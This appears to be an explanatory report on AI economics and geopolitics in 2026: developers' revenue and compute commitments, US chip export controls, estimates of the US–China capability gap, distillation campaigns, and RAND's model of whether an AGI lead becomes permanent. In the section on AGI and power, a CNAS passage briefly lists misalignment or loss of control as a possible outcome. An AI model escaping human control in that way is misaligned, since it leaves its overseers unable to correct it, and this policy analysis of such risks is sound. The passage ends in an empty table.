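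OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion of them. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. They include more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026). That share measures adoption by very large American firms, and small firms may be far behind.

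Chinese developers have many users but little revenue. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, yet China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. 80,000 Hours attributes the low revenue partly to the Chinese companies giving away their best models.

Customers have some power over developers too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from five customers and nearly half comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of the three dropped Claude from its marketplace, Anthropic would have to win back the buyers there by selling to them directly.

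### How sales pay for more compute

Developers sell access to a model and spend the revenue on compute to train a better one. Investors speed this up by paying now for revenue they expect later.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which only $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Each dollar of compute brought in $0.40 of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because Anthropic had ordered the capacity 12 to 18 months before demand surged. If demand had been weak, the same orders would have made revenue per dollar of compute very low.

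Developers therefore depend on how chips are allocated long before they know how many they will need. In the third quarter Anthropic ran short of compute and spent $5 billion on more under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Together with $2 billion of charges for a donation programme, this turned a profit into an operating loss. A company with less money might have had to turn customers away.

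Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending regardless of use, while many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its compute commitments up to the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year. Revenue at the third-quarter pace would be about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by more than half to cover these commitments alone.

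Anthropic could afford to delay a model for a few months, though it might lose customers to rivals. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it sold shares at $83 each and expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times). Together, these sums would cover the average bill for about two years without any revenue.

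CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. SpaceX's total rose to $86.2 billion after its banks sold additional shares, so whether Anthropic set a record depends on which shares are counted. Anthropic's total includes a $26 billion private placement, in which chosen investors bought shares directly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that Nvidia was to buy $10 billion of those shares. A chip maker that invests in a company that rents its chips is partly financing its own sales, and if AI revenue disappointed, it would lose on both the investment and the sales.

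Investors can change their minds quickly. Saini and Wang (2026) report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company disclosed financial details. By the end of the first day of trading, the valuation was back to about $2 trillion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that day to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". He is better placed to keep this promise than most chief executives, because a special class of shares lets the seven founders largely control the company. But the founders can't use their votes to cancel a contract with Google, and a low share price would make raising more money expensive.

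Finally, developers need a steady supply of new models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blames the slowdown partly on models that users disliked and on a strong release from OpenAI. He also reads the prospectus as a bet on AI that builds its own successors, since Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't develop such AI. One quarter of slower growth can have many causes, but a company with these bills has good reason to avoid another.

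### American export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration extended US export controls from particular Chinese companies, including Huawei, to all of China. The new rules covered equipment for making advanced chips, and AI chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with one another. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, which the rules allowed. In October 2023 the administration closed this loophole by judging chips mainly on their processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at calculation but had plenty of fast memory, so it still ran AI models well.

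The ban on high-bandwidth memory followed in December 2024. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration announced chip quotas for most of the world, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The Trump administration withdrew the quotas in May, before they took effect. It had stopped H20 sales in April, but by August it was allowing them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

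In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than it had previously allowed, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. According to 80,000 Hours, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect China's own chip industry.

The early rules helped American developers by weakening their competitors, and helped Huawei by giving it customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best products. Nvidia lost sales in China, but perhaps not many overall, because demand exceeds supply elsewhere. Amazon, for instance, says it won't have enough compute for its customers this year or next. The H200 decision helped Nvidia, the American treasury and any Chinese developer that Beijing allowed to buy the chip.

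Some of the people who argue for looser rules have a stake in them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has lost its Chinese market because of the controls, and he wants to keep Chinese developers on American technology. David Sacks pushed for looser rules as the White House's AI adviser while he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies, by the *New York Times*'s count. Sacks says ethics officials approved this. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

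### How China gets American chips anyway

80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these chips legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards normally used for gaming and design, because these fall just under the export limits.

Smugglers bring in other chips. In one case, they replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with labels for an invented brand. Their network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. That is very little compared with the industry's spending, but nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

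Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to Nvidia's best chips. American rules stop Nvidia from selling them these chips but don't stop them from renting the same chips abroad. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, though most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

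### Have the controls worked?

The best evidence that enforcement matters comes from Malaysia. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. This shows that pressure on a transit country can close a route. China may still have lost less than 80 percent of the compute, since buyers could have found another route or rented the servers without importing them.

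China's shortage of advanced chips and memory is also consistent with the controls working. 80,000 Hours attributes the 50-to-1 gap in production largely to the controls. This may overstate their effect, because China's chip industry was already well behind before 2022 and some of the gap would exist without them. The ban on advanced lithography machines probably matters most, because it limits every later step and such large machines are hard to smuggle or rent.

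Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, a small gap for a country with a sixteenth of the compute. Chinese developers reached that level partly by using American chips and training on the answers of American models. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that compute alone would put them about 13 months behind. The results so far are therefore mostly evidence about leaky export controls, although critics conclude that the controls have failed. Tighter controls might do more, or they might push China to build its own supply sooner.

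Whether the controls have worked also depends on their aim. They have not kept China from building strong models, but they have probably made doing so somewhat slower and more expensive. Nobody can say exactly how much without knowing what China would have built otherwise.

### Is compute a good point of control?

Export controls are one way governments can influence AI by controlling compute. Three features make compute easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, such as data and algorithms. Large amounts are detectable, because a big data centre needs a site, a grid connection and a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable: an owner can stop someone from using it, whereas anyone who has read a published algorithm can use it for ever. Its supply is also concentrated, so a government that wants to affect every advanced chip can start with one lithography company, one main manufacturer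 and three makers of memory.

Governments could also use these methods for purposes other than hurting a rival. For example, one government could require cloud companies to report very large training runs, or two governments could use chip counts to check that both were keeping an agreement.

It is harder to see how people use compute than to see that they have it. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose the split between research and customers. An inspector who counted its chips would learn how much it could train, but would need access to the company's records or a device on the chips to find out whether it was training a new model. Renting compute causes a similar problem for export rules, because they apply to where the hardware is, and the customer may be in another country. Rules requiring cloud companies to identify their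 customers would help if the countries that host the data centres agreed to enforce them.

Efficiency gains weaken any fixed limit on compute. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek claimed to have trained a model that rivalled the best American ones for $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. The figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier research or the cost of the chips. Even so, if a given capability takes less compute each year, a limit that stops dangerous models today will miss them later unless someone keeps lowering it. A lower limit covers more ordinary users and is harder to enforce. Efficiency gains also help those with the most chips, so they may not help a follower catch up.

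Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so controls on training cannot restrict its use once it is public. Most of China's leading developers release their best models this way. A government can still limit how many copies someone runs, because a service with millions of users needs a data centre, but a criminal group that needs only a few copies may be able to run them on hardware that no rule covers.

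Domestic Chinese chips are the slowest of these limits on American power to take effect, and perhaps the most serious. Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, in large part because of memory constraints. But every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, and Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that it will accept less compute now for more independence later. American power over China's compute would shrink as Chinese factories improved, but Washington would keep its power over American developers, whose chips, clouds and investors are mostly within its reach.

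## How far ahead are the leaders?

Researchers estimate the lead by finding how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best current one. They can't measure today's lead directly because the follower hasn't yet reached the leader's current level. The gap they find equals today's lead only if both sides keep improving at the same speed, so anyone who plans with a published lead is forecasting that they will.

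### Matching scores to dates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap between China and the United States with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago an American model first beat that score. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. In data through December 2025, the gap averages seven months and ranges from four to 14 months.

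The measured gap rises and falls because companies release models periodically. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024. The gap grew each day until it reached 14 months, then dropped when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. It is therefore much larger when measured just before a big Chinese release than just after.

The result also depends on the starting date. It is reasonable to count either from when a model first reached a given level or from when that level stopped being the best available. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August. Counting from GPT-5's release puts Anthropic three and a half months behind. But GPT-5's level was still roughly the best available until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, so Epoch's rule, which counts from that later date, would put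 Anthropic only about a week behind.

A third method converts points into months. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, among the best Chinese models of 2025, scored 145.3. At that rate, the 8.7-point difference equals about seven and a half months of progress, close to Epoch's average. However, Epoch's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a range equal to more than 11 months of progress, so a planner can't tell from one model's score whether the gap is five months or nine.

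### Release dates and benchmarks

Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Its writer therefore adds two months to the American lead, which is a personal estimate. This adjustment would be unnecessary if Chinese developers held their models back for as long.

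Benchmark choice can matter more. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19 times and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 12 times, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that K3 also took first place on a popular coding leaderboard. But a joint American and British government assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so the government assessment is probably better evidence, though only about cyber capabilities.

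The units can mislead too. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and MeriTalk quotes its conclusion that the gap has "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote. The Next Web (2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464, and 2.7 percent is the difference divided by the lower rating. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Voters also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini about 56 percent of the time, and those two models are almost six ECI points apart, or five months of progress. A gap that looks "effectively closed" in Arena ratings could therefore still amount to five months of progress.

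### Open-weight models and American rivals

Planners can use the open-weight lag to estimate how soon anyone will be able to download something like today's best model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points. At a rate of 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months rather than four. The measured lag is probably shorter because a leader that has just made a big jump can be many points ahead of a level it left only recently.

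Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this lag should be similar to the gap between the US and China. It is shorter than Epoch's seven months partly because it covers a later period. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also saw the open-weight gap narrow, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. The trend may have reversed by late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could widen to nine months, after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers made their models harder to copy.

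American developers are much closer to one another. Google took the top ECI score from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later with o3. Google led again that November. By late 2026 Anthropic ranked first on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. A company can be well ahead of every Chinese developer while leading its nearest rival by only weeks, or not at all.

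### Turning compute into months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that compute alone would put China about 13 months behind. According to ChinaTalk, IFP takes the American compute advantage of about 16 to 1, which already counts what Chinese developers rent abroad, and converts it into months using the historical relationship between compute and capability. IFP then estimates that distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) shortens China's lag by about 6.5 months.

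Sixteen is four doublings, so 13 months is 3.25 months per doubling. The expected lead in months is 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio).

| American advantage in compute | Doublings | Expected lead (months) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 4 to 1 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 5 to 1 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| 10 to 1 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 16 to 1 | 4 | 13 |

By this conversion, the 6.5 months that distillation recovers equal two doublings of compute, or a fourfold increase, and a year of progress at the frontier equals about a 13-fold increase. The yearly figure is presumably that high because developers find better methods as well as buying more chips.

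The formula assumes that every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, whether from one unit to two or from eight to 16. It also assumes that both sides use compute equally well and devote similar shares of it to building better models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States has five times China's compute but expects a lead of only three to six months, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. The best American developer might have much more or much less than 16 times the compute of its best Chinese competitor.

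How much distillation explains depends heavily on the ratio. If the ratio were five to one, as Segal's figures imply, compute alone would predict a lead of seven and a half months. That is roughly the lead Epoch observes, so distillation would explain almost nothing.

### How many independent estimates are there?

Epoch measures the gap from test scores, while IFP's 13 months come from compute, so the two estimates are independent but don't measure the same thing. The 6.5 months that IFP subtracts for distillation are less independent. IFP calibrated them on experiments such as DeepSeek's training of smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. But ChinaTalk calls this evidence scarce, and 13 minus 6.5 equals the gap people already believed in. With so little evidence, many other values would have been defensible, and it would be natural to prefer the one that gives the expected gap.

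Several other reports of the same result add little independent evidence. 80,000 Hours' claim that distillation is worth four times as many chips comes from IFP. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation, but Khan also works with IFP and co-wrote its August report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The evidence that Chinese models are about half a year behind is reasonably good, but the claim that they would be a year behind without distillation depends mostly on one calculation.

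### What a follower gains by staying close

ChinaTalk prefers the term *drafting* to *distillation*. In cycling, drafting means riding close behind another rider, where there is less wind and keeping up takes less effort. In AI, the term covers every way a follower benefits from the leader's work, including distillation.

Distillation helps followers because the leader has already done the hard part. American developers now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes. A follower can train on the leader's successful solutions instead. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger model.

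In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Very small distilled models perform much worse than the original. On a maths competition where R1 scored 79.8 percent, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Copies may also do better on popular benchmarks than in ordinary use. A follower that wants strong reasoning will probably still need to do its own reinforcement learning.

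Ideas also spread as researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk at parties. Sometimes a follower gains just from learning that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Ho doubts that the spread of ideas closes much of the gap between rich and poor developers, because the rich ones copy too. Even a follower who understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving its own models during that time.

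Waiting makes data cheaper as well. Leading developers pay high prices for new datasets and for training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model can practise, but months later the sellers often offer the same products to everyone for much less. Followers can also adopt efficiency improvements that the leader has already tested, and spies may steal research secrets or a model's parameters. ChinaTalk's writer therefore suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months, but has no measurement of the additional benefit.

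### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation is a normal technique. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it (CNAS 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation "adversarial" when a company covertly or indirectly accesses another's model to copy its abilities, often in breach of the terms of use.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published warnings about distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) by April 2026, when Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said MiniMax collected about 13 million of these and concentrated on *agentic coding*, where a model writes and tests software largely by itself. Ho thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (word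 fragments), while about four billion are enough to distil R1. In September Anthropic said five Chinese firms had taken more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million taken by Alibaba.

The totals may have grown partly because Anthropic got better at detecting such campaigns. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and in a post on AI leadership in 2028 it asks for tighter export controls and action against distillation.

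Tom's Hardware notes that several Chinese developers deny the accusations. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American companies are calling a widely accepted industry technique theft.

The regularity of the lag is one argument for the importance of distillation. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* says a steady delay of a few months looks more like a cycle of copying and release than independent invention. But Ho thinks the lag has been steady because the gap in compute has been steady. Both explanations predict a steady lag, so its regularity isn't evidence for one over the other.

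### Can American developers stop it?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting answers to train other models. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses on these grounds. It says early evidence suggests that these distillers now collect 90–99 percent less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5–7 percent of its revenue.

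Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. Its estimate may miss any harvesting it fails to detect. Resellers offer Chinese users access to Claude through other countries, and some sell the resulting conversations as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning helps least with agentic coding, because customers need to see the code and the actions the model takes, and a follower can check the code by running it. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have drawn most on the leaders' models in this area.

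If distillation is worth 6.5 months, as IFP estimates, the gap should widen substantially once the countermeasures stop the harvesting. But Washington restricted chip rentals at about the same time, so a wider gap in 2027 could have either cause.

### Do Chinese developers simply use compute better?

Some observers think Chinese developers are close to the leaders because they have learned to use computing power more efficiently. DW reports that Kimi K3 matches or beats Claude on some tests with far less computing power. DeepSeek's R1 needed perhaps a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative. A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for more efficient methods, and a small developer loses less when a risky experiment fails.

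Ho replies that developers with more compute can run more experiments, and finding better methods takes a lot of experiments. They can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and they can adopt any efficiency methods Chinese developers publish. It is also unclear how little compute K3 used, since the White House says Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American developers.

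This reply makes it unlikely that Chinese developers are more efficient overall, but it doesn't rule out some advantage. In IFP's calculation, using compute four times as efficiently would narrow the gap by 6.5 months, the same amount as distillation. A mix of the two would fit equally well, and Ho admits that his evidence is limited.

AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One Chinese account says he argued that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance pull ahead. If he is right, distillation explains why Chinese developers stay close, but they would need something else to take the lead.

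### Acting on "six months"

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. IFP says the government could double the current lead by the end of 2027 with powers it already has, but planners can't judge whether that would be enough unless they know what they need the lead for.

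A government that wants to protect hospitals and banks before criminals can download AI with today's best hacking abilities should plan for the shortest credible lag, about four months, because preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late. It should also prefer tests of cyber skills to a general index. Officials deciding how much to spend on stopping distillation need to know how far behind China would be without distillation, but the only estimate they have for that, 13 months, is much weaker. It is also unclear how a deliberate American slowdown would change the gap, since it would leave followers with less to copy.

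An American developer's closest competitor may be another American company. Suppose a developer believes China is six months behind and plans to test a finished model for five months before release. If China is seven months behind, which is Epoch's average, the developer will finish testing with two months to spare. If the lag is four months, China will catch up a month before testing ends. But if another American company is 16 days behind, as OpenAI was in April 2025, the developer will lose its lead in the third week of testing.

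## Can a temporary lead become permanent?

A lead of six or seven months matters much more if its holder can use it to stay ahead permanently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defines as technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". The size of the advantage needed depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because a would-be ruler has to survive attacks from everyone else.

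Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would be enough to make a temporary lead permanent. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the dominant belief in Washington is that whoever reaches AGI first gains a durable and possibly permanent lead. The paper questions this belief, which it says drives hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

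### Why leads usually erode

In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an advantage could become decisive even if progress were gradual. He is answering sceptics who say that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They add that trade and theft spread innovations, and that weaker countries form coalitions against the frontrunner.

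AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that a runaway lead requires a breakthrough that its owner can defend. So far, followers have copied most AI breakthroughs within months. A government that fell behind on AGI would also try hard to take it from the leader. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

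In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says the countries that led past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the inventions. Spreading a technology this way can take decades. Ding told the South China Morning Post (*China vs. USA*, 2026) that electricity raised American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo, because the gains depended on other inventions, such as better turbines.

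Ding concludes in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) that the United States should prepare for the long process of adopting AI rather than a short race to AGI. He would judge a country by whether small businesses in places like Iowa or Qinghai can use what its best laboratories invent. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he told the Senate that, by that standard, China was far from being a science and technology superpower.

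*Diffusion* can mean a technology's spread from the leader to its rivals, which shrinks the lead, or its spread through the leader's own economy, which may increase the lead. Ding mostly means the second. A country that adopts AI faster could stay richer for decades even if its rival's models were just as good. In Ding's account, Huawei's lead reinforces itself because, with Nvidia shut out of China, the company can win customers and spend the proceeds on better chips.

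AI might also spread faster than electricity did. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but an AGI could presumably do much of the work of installing itself. Ding's history is good evidence about earlier technologies, but weaker evidence about AGI, because AGI could replace the people who had to put those technologies to use.

### From AGI to power

CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the country that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence. To do that, AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and this may sometimes be unworkable. For example, a government might use AGI to design a better submarine in a week and then wait years for a shipyard to build it.

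CNAS lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, misalignment or loss of control, and political effects. Some of these could leave the country that has AGI weaker than before, for example if it lost control of its systems or if mass unemployment turned its citizens against the government.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to domination. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not give a country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack in the real world, and the rival could respond by using decoys, moving its forces at random, cutting systems off from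 networks and adding other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a country with an enormous economic advantage could not safely invade.

Fearon's argument applies more strongly to countries with nuclear weapons than to countries without them. It also concerns invasion, and a much richer country has other ways to get what it wants. So it still matters whether an early lead in AI could become a very large and lasting economic lead.

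### RAND's model

Tobias Sytsma's 2026 study for RAND introduces the term *decisive economic advantage* for a lead that feedback widens until the follower can't realistically restore the balance. A country with this advantage may still be only slightly ahead, whereas one with a decisive strategic advantage could already dominate its rivals.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each produces goods with capital, human labour and AGI that can do any job a person can. The model tracks gaps in technology (x), deployment (z), hardware (h) and income (y). Technology is how productive each worker is, human or AI, while deployment is how much AI labour the economy uses. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so zero means parity and 0.25 means the leader is about 28 percent ahead.

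If investment adjusts quickly and hardware is ample, the income gap is y = x + z. A leader with 28 percent better technology and 28 percent more AI-augmented labour per person would have about 65 percent more income.

Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in x = λx·x + β·z
- change in z = λz·z + ρ·x
- change in h = λh·h + μ·y

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
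|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
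| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative λ is a decay rate. At λx = −0.14, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, as in an intelligence explosion.

In the model, hardware becomes scarce when the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware. The shortage then slows deployment, and the leader can learn only from the AI it has the chips to run.

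With ample hardware, a lead can grow through a "flywheel": companies use more AI, learn from using it, build better AI and therefore use even more. Suppose both decay rates are negative and start with a technology gap of 1. It can sustain a deployment gap of ρ divided by the size of λz. That deployment gap can in turn sustain a technology gap of βρ divided by λx·λz. If the result is more than 1, the loop returns more than it started with and the lead grows. The condition is therefore:

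βρ > λx·λz

With scarce hardware, the leader has to spend its extra income on chips and data centres before it can learn from more deployment. If investment adjusts quickly and λx is negative, the lead grows when:

βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

A chip shortage therefore doesn't necessarily help the follower. It slows the leader, but a leader that spends enough of its income on hardware can use the shortage to keep a poorer rival from catching up. Slow investment usually delays divergence without preventing it, and it can't prevent divergence when hardware is plentiful.

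### Four possible futures

RAND illustrates the model with four archetypes. In the *scaling wall*, leads fade quickly and feedback is weak. The *stable gap* has moderate feedback. The *flywheel* has very strong feedback between technology and deployment, although each gap would close quickly by itself. In the *intelligence explosion*, λx is 0.1, so the technology gap feeds itself. Putting RAND's values into the two conditions gives:

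| Archetype | Ample hardware: βρ against λx·λz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx·(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, closes | 0.0005 < 0.06, closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, grows | 0.01 < 0.015, closes |
| Flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, grows | 0.09 > 0.02, grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01, grows | 0.015 > 0.005, grows |

The flywheel shows that a lead can keep growing without an intelligence explosion. The stable gap shows that the same economy diverges when chips are plentiful and converges when they are scarce.

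Gaps grow and close at very different speeds. The flywheel's gaps eventually double about every year with ample hardware and about every four and a half years with scarce hardware. The stable gap under scarce hardware does close, but it takes roughly 32 years to halve, so a follower would hardly notice the difference between that and a permanent lead.

### What the simulations found

RAND ran the model 4,000 times, drawing parameters at random from the ranges above and simulating 20 years in each run. The runs cover head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow investment.

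Only 20 to 24 percent of runs converge, depending on these settings. Between 39 and 62 percent reach a hundredfold income gap by year 20, which requires the leader to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year. In the remaining runs the lead grows in principle, but after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer.

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more likely. With fast investment, the share of runs with such a gap rises from 46 percent after a three-month head start to 62 percent after a 24-month one. But the share of runs that converge barely changes. In this model, whether the gap grows depends on the strength of the feedback, and the length of the head start affects how large a growing gap becomes.

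Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, have a positive λx. These runs also reach the gap sooner than the others, after about ten years on average. The hardware loop accounts for 80 of the remaining 82 runs and the flywheel for two. The flywheel rarely produces such a large gap by itself because deployment outgrows the available hardware, and the leader then has to keep buying chips to pull further ahead.

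### Could the follower stop it?

RAND also tests policies a follower could adopt once the leader is five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's AI research and deployment. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower and its allies use standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevents by year 20.

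| Policy | Strength | With positive λx | Without positive λx |
|---|---|---:|---:|
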